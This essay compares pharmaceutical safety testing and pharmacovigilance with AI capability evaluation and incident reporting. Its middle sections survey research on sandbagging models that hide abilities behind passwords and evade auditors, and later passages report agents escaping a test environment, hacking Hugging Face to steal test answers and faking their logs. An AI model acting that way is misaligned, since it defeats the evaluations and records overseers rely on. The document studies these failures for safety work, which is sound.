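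Volunteers use the product as heavily as its label allows. In a sunscreen trial, they cover at least 75% of their skin and reapply every two hours. In an antiseptic handrub trial, they might use it 100 times, as some health workers do in a single shift. The product contains the highest proposed concentration of the active ingredient. Researchers normally test at least four formulations, choosing the ones that laboratory tests on human skin suggest the body will absorb most.

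The FDA asks for the upper range of blood levels and the variation between people, and uses these with animal data to estimate a safety margin. But the volunteers should resemble ordinary users, so researchers do not seek out the people who absorb the most. A larger trial is more likely to include some of them. A random sample needs 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 5%. The FDA does not specify a sample size, but says it should be large enough to estimate the maximum exposure.

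This design resembles a test for a capability ceiling. The label sets the conditions of the trial, as the stated methods and budget do in a capability test. AI evaluators could adapt the laboratory step by trying many elicitation methods in small tests, then running full tests on only the strongest few.

### Trying to defeat a deterrent

Some manufacturers formulate opioid painkillers to make tampering harder or less rewarding. Under the FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), laboratory staff first try to defeat the deterrent, using what they know about the product. The tampered version that releases the most opioid then goes into a clinical study.

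The participants in that study are experienced recreational drug users. A preliminary round removes anyone who cannot tell the opioid from a placebo. In the usual design, the rest take a placebo, an ordinary opioid and the tampered product in random order, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each one from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and the researchers record each person's highest rating.

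The main analysis averages those peaks. Let μP, μC and μT be the mean peak ratings for the placebo, the ordinary opioid and the tampered product. The ordinary opioid is the positive control, and the study is valid only if μC − μP is clearly more than a margin of at least 15 points. To show deterrence, the company then has to show that

μC − μT > δ(μC − 50),

where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that it chose in advance.

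Suppose 40 people take part, μP is 52, everyone rates the ordinary opioid 85, and δ is 0.3. If 30 people rate the tampered product 50 and the other ten rate it 90, μT is 60. The reduction is 25 points, well above the required 0.3 × 35 = 10.5. The product also passes a secondary test the FDA recommends, which requires more than half the participants to have a reduction of at least 30%. Yet a quarter of the participants liked the tampered product more than the ordinary opioid.

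That may be acceptable for a drug, because the FDA expects products to reduce abuse meaningfully, not to prevent it entirely. For an AI model's safeguards, the ten people who got past the deterrent would be the main result. The FDA also warns that blocking one route of abuse can push people toward a riskier one, just as an attacker switches methods when one stops working.

These studies can produce unwelcome results. An FDA briefing document describes Apadaz, an opioid whose label states that the company's studies did not show the expected deterrent properties.

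### Assay sensitivity

A study has assay sensitivity if it can detect an effect of the size that matters. In a thorough QT study, researchers usually demonstrate this with the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, calls overwhelmingly the preferred positive control. If the study detects moxifloxacin's effect but finds none from the new drug, the null result is evidence that the new drug has no effect large enough to matter. A study that detects neither has failed, because it hasn't shown that it could detect such an effect.

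A confidence limit cannot show whether a study was able to detect an effect. Suppose a new drug actually lengthens the QT interval by 12 milliseconds, but the researchers take every electrocardiogram at the wrong time and record only a quarter of any drug's effect. They would measure about 3 milliseconds, and with a standard error of 2 the upper limit would be 6.3. The drug would pass, and adding volunteers would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A positive control with a true effect of 5 milliseconds would measure 1.25 milliseconds, which is hard to distinguish from zero, so the researchers would know something was wrong.

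The size of the control's effect matters too. A drug that lengthened the interval by 50 milliseconds would show up as 12.5 milliseconds even in this faulty study, and the researchers might conclude that their measurements were accurate. ICH therefore recommends a control with an effect of about 5 milliseconds, near the threshold of concern. If other drugs in the new drug's class are known to lengthen the interval, ICH suggests considering one of them as the control.

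Later guidance sometimes lets a company omit the positive control if it has tested the drug at a high enough multiple of patients' exposure, because a real effect should be easier to see at that level. Extra effort in an AI test does not give the same assurance if the model hides its ability no matter how hard evaluators try.

### How much a null result is worth

Kaur puts assay sensitivity into a formula. Let q1 be the chance that a testing procedure succeeds on a model with the capability, and q0 the chance that it succeeds on a model without it. A null result then provides

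|log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]| bits of evidence,

where each bit halves the odds that the model has the capability.

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, the fraction is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, giving 3.17 bits. If q0 is 0.85, the fraction is 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds, giving only 0.58 bits. The second procedure succeeds on almost every model, so its failures provide little evidence about which kind of model was tested. The table below starts from a 50% chance that the model has the capability.

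| q1 | q0 | Evidence from a null result | Chance of capability after a null result | Chance of capability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 bits | 41% | 100% |

The last row describes a test that misses most true cases but never gives a false positive. A success is therefore conclusive, but a failure barely changes the odds.

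By Kaur's figures, one null result from the procedure in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the suspected harm rate is 0.1%. Five independent null results from the procedure in the second row total 2.92 bits, less than a single null result from the first procedure.

Evaluators can estimate q1 only with a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The public summary of the UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol recommends a baseline and a pilot study but does not mention a positive control.

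A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of q1. If a procedure succeeds on nine out of ten, the lower 95% confidence limit on q1 is 61%. If q1 is that low and q0 is 0.1, a null result provides 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and it lowers a 50% chance to 30% instead of 10%.

Kaur considers q0 even harder to estimate, because evaluators need models that they know lack the capability. Such a model can still succeed if it guesses correctly, if the grader is lenient, or if the elicitation itself teaches the skill. If evaluators can only put an upper bound on q0, they can use that bound in the formula to get a cautious value for the evidence.

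### Locking an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make positive controls. The researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can measure how much ability a model is hiding, then test how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

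Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. A single example often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the examples came from a weaker model, the fine-tuned model often performed well below its true ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had relied on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

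They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct answer to reward. Evaluators could have the same problem with a dangerous task that no person can demonstrate and the model almost never appears to complete.

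*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models of this kind. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, prompting could recover some hidden abilities, only fine-tuning worked for programming, and one way of steering a model's internal activity failed.

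### The UK sandbagging audits

The positive controls were harder to detect when evaluators did not know which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were hiding abilities.

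After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had accused all three honest models of hiding ability and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release, though it was hiding ability on nearly every task. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in its answers. This is close to what Mahran proved possible in theory. One of the honest models was a copy of that smaller model, disguised to look bigger, so the auditors expected more of it and found its mistakes suspicious.

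The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but they also wrongly cleared Oak, the other hiding model, which they had flagged earlier. They finished with two out of five correct. Oak hid only its hacking ability, and the auditors ran out of time to fine-tune it on a hacking task.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at showing which models had hidden them. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the task being tested brought both Cedar and Oak up to at least their full performance wherever they were hiding ability, although the researchers established this for Oak only after the exercise. Fine-tuning on other tasks unlocked much of Cedar's ability but none of Oak's hacking ability, so Oak is a real example of a model that sandbags on one task and isn't corrected by training on others.

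The honest models' results show why q0 matters. One of these models gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions after a single example. Several came close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking task, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13. An auditor who treated every large gain as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly concluded that honest models were sandbagging and overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

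These false alarms matter less to a developer estimating the upper limit of a model's capability. If fine-tuning on one example turns a model that hacks poorly into one that hacks well, an attacker who can fine-tune the model can do the same, whether or not it was hiding its ability. The higher score is misleading only if the attackers in the threat scenario cannot fine-tune, or if the gain comes from a quirk of the test, like the predictable tic-tac-toe opponent. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it is there.

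### Results from 2026

Le and colleagues found a way to recover a model's hidden abilities without retraining it. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it holds back, find a few places where the two differ, and set the activity there to its honest values. The table shows how much of the gap between hidden and full performance this closed. The figure can exceed 100% because an edited model sometimes does slightly better than it did with its ability unlocked.

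| How the ability was hidden | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Password lock (eleven models) | 94–101% |
| Password locks from *The Elicitation Game* (three models) | 99%, 94% and 44% |
| Reinforcement learning (three model families) | 95–101% |
| Instructions in the prompt (five models) | 24–100% |
| Password lock plus circuit breaking | None |

Circuit breaking trains a model further so that its internal activity, not just its answers, changes when the password is missing. Edits to such a model did not last, because the model disrupted its own activity again in later steps.

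If the eleven models in the first row were an independent sample of the models an evaluator might encounter, eleven successes would put the lower 95% confidence limit on q1 at 76%. Two successes out of two, as with Cedar and Oak, would put it at only 22%. But Le and colleagues made all eleven models in much the same way, so the 76% applies only to locks of that type.

The experiments also gave the method some help, because the honest values for the password-locked models came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. That paper's method instead writes the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability, and uses the resulting activity as a substitute for honest behavior. Le and colleagues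 suggest that a few honest examples would also be enough.

In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit had gone about 60% of the way to the honest value, and then rose sharply. An evaluator who tried edits of 10%, 20% and 40% would have seen almost no improvement and might have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, covers cases where people cannot fully check a model's answers. It tested models trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on examples reliably brought out their ability when it was followed by or combined with reinforcement learning. According to a summary from MATS, a research training program, neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to exploit weaknesses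 in the scoring, and fine-tuning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Even the combination failed if a model could tell training from real use, because it could perform well during training and sandbag again afterward.

### Whether artificial hiding resembles the real thing

Moxifloxacin is a useful control because it does lengthen the QT interval. Researchers train a password-locked model to hide an ability, and a procedure that defeats the lock may not work when a model's ability is hidden for other reasons.

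Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to expect artificial locks to be easier to open than natural ones. A password lock can follow one simple rule, while natural hiding might depend on context in complicated ways. Researchers had also trained the models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small-scale test, models that had the lock from the start of their training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models that acquired it later.

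Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that deliberately sandbags might also adapt, either by performing well whenever it suspects it is being trained or by failing so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward. But they think a real sandbagger could be easier to catch than Cedar, because it might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and evaluators could read that reasoning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that the 2026 experiments with weak supervision used short, single-step tasks, which offer fewer chances for subtle sabotage than long projects.

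Existing results show that a method that works against one kind of hiding may not work against another. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. In models that were merely following an instruction to underperform, this typically about doubled the score. In Cedar and Oak, the best score was on average only 9% higher on tasks where they hid ability, and 4% higher on tasks where they did not. An evaluator who had checked the noise method only on the first kind of model would have greatly overestimated q1 for the second. Le and colleagues found that hiding through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each left a different internal trace, so an edit designed for one did not work on the others.

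Abilities can also stay hidden without deception, as GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability did before Naptime. Cases like this could serve as natural positive controls. A developer could take an older model whose ability was discovered late, give it to evaluators who do not know the successful method, and see how often they find the ability. The main difficulty is that good evaluators will usually have read about the method already.

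Repetition also achieves less when evaluators are unsure how a model might hide an ability. Suppose a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on models with ordinary locks and never on models that lack the capability. Suppose also that 20% of capable models would hide it in a way the procedure can never overcome. If the chance that the model is capable starts at 50%, one null result lowers it to 0.28/1.28, or 22%. Four more lower it only to 17%, and further repetition would not take it below that. Kaur's formula would give a chance of 0.001% if q1 were set to 0.9 and the five results were treated as independent. To get below 17%, evaluators would need a positive control that hides its ability in the resistant way, and a procedure that works on it.

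## Finding rare harms after release

A drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 will probably harm nobody in the trials before approval and about 100 of the first million people who take it afterward. Regulators accept this because trials large enough to find such harms would keep useful drugs from patients for years. They rely on pharmacovigilance, which tracks reports of harm after approval. AI companies and governments have started to build similar systems for AI models, but most of the conditions that make pharmacovigilance work don't hold for deliberate misuse.

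### What trials leave unknown

*ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (European Medicines Agency, 1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug before it is approved for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. Trials of this size should give a good estimate of any harm that affects about 1% of patients within three months. Regulators do not expect them to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000.

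| True rate of harm | Chance that none of 1,500 patients is harmed | Expected cases in the next million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | nearly 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

Harms that develop slowly are even harder to find. If none of the 100 patients who take the drug for a year has a serious reaction, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the rate of such reactions, as does the guideline. Many companies test only slightly more people than the guideline suggests. The median number of patients tested was 1,708 for 161 standard medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010, and 438 for 39 medicines for rare diseases.

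### Spontaneous reports

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies send regulators spontaneous reports of harm, which require only a suspicion that the drug was the cause. The Dutch center for these reports receives 20,000 to 25,000 a year, according to *SurVigilance* (2025), which describes software for collecting data from such centers.

Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so regulators cannot calculate a rate of harm from these reports. But they can check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. The proportional reporting ratio is that share divided by the same harm's share of reports about other drugs.

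Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 20 concern liver failure, and 50,000 reports about other drugs, of which 100 do. The ratio is

(20/1,000) / (100/50,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but publicity might explain the result. The ratio can also miss real harm, because it depends on what else people report. If a news story about a harmless rash prompted another 1,000 reports about the new drug, liver failure would account for 20 of 2,000 reports and the ratio would fall to 5, although the drug would be just as dangerous.

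For these reasons, statisticians treat a high ratio as a signal that needs investigation. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) recommends estimating how strong each signal is, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of only classifying drugs as having a signal or not.

Researchers can follow up a signal with a database study, which links prescriptions to medical records. This tells them how many people took the drug and lets them compare those people with similar people who took something else. The patients weren't randomly assigned to a drug, so the groups may still differ in ways the records don't show. If the harm looks real and serious, the regulator can add a warning, restrict who gets the drug, or take it off the market.

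### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in the United States in 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval, more than three times the guideline's total, and their results did not show an increased risk of heart attack.

The first strong warning came from the VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. As the ICH guideline points out, a trial that compares only two active drugs does not reveal the background rate of harm.

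A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. It tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel in 2,586 people. On rofecoxib, 46 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event in 3,059 patient-years (1.50 per 100), compared with 26 in 3,327 patient-years (0.78 per 100) on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, more than five years after its approval. The next year, a team led by David Graham of the FDA used the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan to estimate that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

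By APPROVe's figures, rofecoxib caused about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took it for a year, so this harm was not rare. It was hard to notice because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Spontaneous reports work much better for harms that rarely occur without the drug. If a chatbot made ordinary email fraud 10% more common, the increase would be similarly hard to notice.

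### What pharmacovigilance relies on

The system depends on four conditions:

- Society can tolerate the first cases.
- Somebody notices the harm and connects it with the drug.
- Researchers can count, at least roughly, how many people took the drug.
- The regulator or the company can withdraw the drug.

Rofecoxib only partly met the second condition, and the delay was costly. Misuse of AI can fail all four.

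It takes several cases to detect a signal, but one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill more people than any drug in history. Waiting for a first attack is also a poor way to learn about the risk, because a model that would lead to one every ten years on average has a 74% chance of leading to none in its first three years.

Patients usually want their doctor to know what they have taken, whereas attackers hide themselves and their tools. The victim of a break-in may never learn that an AI model helped. Drug harms go unreported too, but in misuse the missing cases are likely to be the most important ones. Suppose 100 novices and ten experts carry out attacks with a model's help, and investigators trace half of the novices' attacks but only a tenth of the experts'. They will have 50 reports about novices and one about an expert. Those reports would be a poor basis for estimating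 the most an attacker can do, because nearly all of them describe novices.

Some AI agents also hide evidence of what they did. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some of them faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. No human attacker was involved, but anyone investigating a person's misuse of such agents would also have to deal with falsified logs.

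A company that runs a model on its own servers can count its users and their requests, but not how many people tried to cause harm, so it cannot work out how often they succeed. Ten successful attacks would suggest a very dangerous model if 20 people had tried, and a much less dangerous one if 20,000 had. When people run a model on their own computers, nobody can count even the ordinary requests, since one download might serve one person or a million.

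How well a withdrawal works also depends on where the model runs. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A developer could withdraw a hosted model within hours, but if the public has already downloaded the weights, a recall can only stop official downloads. People who have the weights can use them indefinitely and copy them for free, whereas leftover supplies of rofecoxib will run out.

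### Ceilings that rise after release

A drug's chemistry stays fixed, so evidence about its safety accumulates as more people take it. If a million people have taken it without liver failure, that is good evidence about its risk to the next million. The evidence can weaken when doctors prescribe the drug to new kinds of patients or alongside new medicines, but regulators can usually see those changes in prescription data.

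A better method can suddenly raise a model's capability ceiling even though its weights stay fixed, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Two years without a serious incident are evidence about the methods people used during that time. That record gives little warning of a jump, because attackers may start using a new method the day someone publishes it.

If the model is hosted, the developer can test the new method and tighten the model's safeguards. If people have downloaded the weights, the old safety record becomes much less useful, but the copies remain in use. Their owners can combine them with tools and training data that did not exist when the developer tested the model. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to estimate what people might be able to do with them years later, and monitoring after release cannot replace that estimate.

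### Where surveillance works well

Developers of hosted models can monitor use more closely than any drug regulator can. A drug company learns about a reaction only if somebody reports it, but an AI developer can keep a record of every request and answer. It can search those records for attempts at misuse that failed or that its safeguards blocked, so it doesn't have to wait for harm. It can close an account the same day, or limit a risky feature to users it has vetted.

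Surveillance can also reveal harms too rare for tests to find. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a certain kind of fraud. A test with 10,000 typical conversations has a 1% chance of including at least one. If the public has 100 million conversations a month, about 100 will involve the fraud, and a monitoring system that catches a fifth of them will find about 20. If a new version of the model tripled the rate, the monthly count would rise to about 60, and the developer would notice within weeks.

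That works for harms that are frequent, visible and individually bearable, such as scams and harassment. But a determined attacker can split a project between several accounts or companies, so no single conversation looks alarming. To help with this, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories.

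### Misuse reports and incident databases

The institute also lists what Anthropic publishes about misuse. The company issued reports in March and August 2025, and its website gives the number of accounts banned and appeals made, along with its reports of child sexual abuse material. These figures measure enforcement, so if bans double, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what share of misuse the company detects. The company could estimate that share by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many it catches.

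Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories. They help identify what kinds of harm occur, but they overrepresent incidents that journalists find interesting and cannot show how often a given model causes harm.

Statistical methods from pharmacovigilance could in principle help with such data. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) covers these methods, but an arXiv search for applications to AI incidents returned only papers on drug safety, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose 30 of 600 incident reports about one model involve cloned voices, compared with 200 of 20,000 about other models. The proportional reporting ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5. The model might have weak safeguards against voice cloning, or it might be one of the few that can produce speech.

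The ratio doesn't require a count of users, so it can be used even when nobody knows how many people run a model. But it needs thousands of reports that name the model and use the same categories of harm. Developers also replace models every few months, so few versions would collect as many reports as a drug that stays on sale for 20 years. The method also could not help with a type of attack that has happened only once.

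### Reporting duties in the European Union

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code that accompanies the act sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

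act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in its reporting template, the Commission tells companies that filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing. This removes one reason to stay silent, and drug regulators likewise accept reports without proof that the drug was to blame.

Companies and lawyers disagree about what counts as serious. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says that the Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from the company. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*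 reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, RubyGems, and that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, though Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act applies. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies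 still decide how, when and what to report.

### Reporting duties in US states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 and set a 72-hour deadline for most incidents.

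*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define such incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a criminal used a model to steal $100 million without hurting anyone, the theft would probably fall outside all four categories.

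Drug regulators can find signals because they collect many reports of suspected harm, most of them minor. A state that collects reports mainly after severe harm will have few to analyze, and they will often arrive too late to prevent the kind of event it fears. California's legislators knowingly narrowed the law in this direction. An analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

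A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena think companies should also have to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure. A lower threshold would bring in more reports and more false alarms, which pharmacovigilance is built to handle. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

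Even a complete set of reports would lack much of the information a drug regulator needs. SB 53, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company, but not how many people were using the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal where members of the public can submit their own reports.

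The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor its first anonymized summary by January 1, 2027. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.
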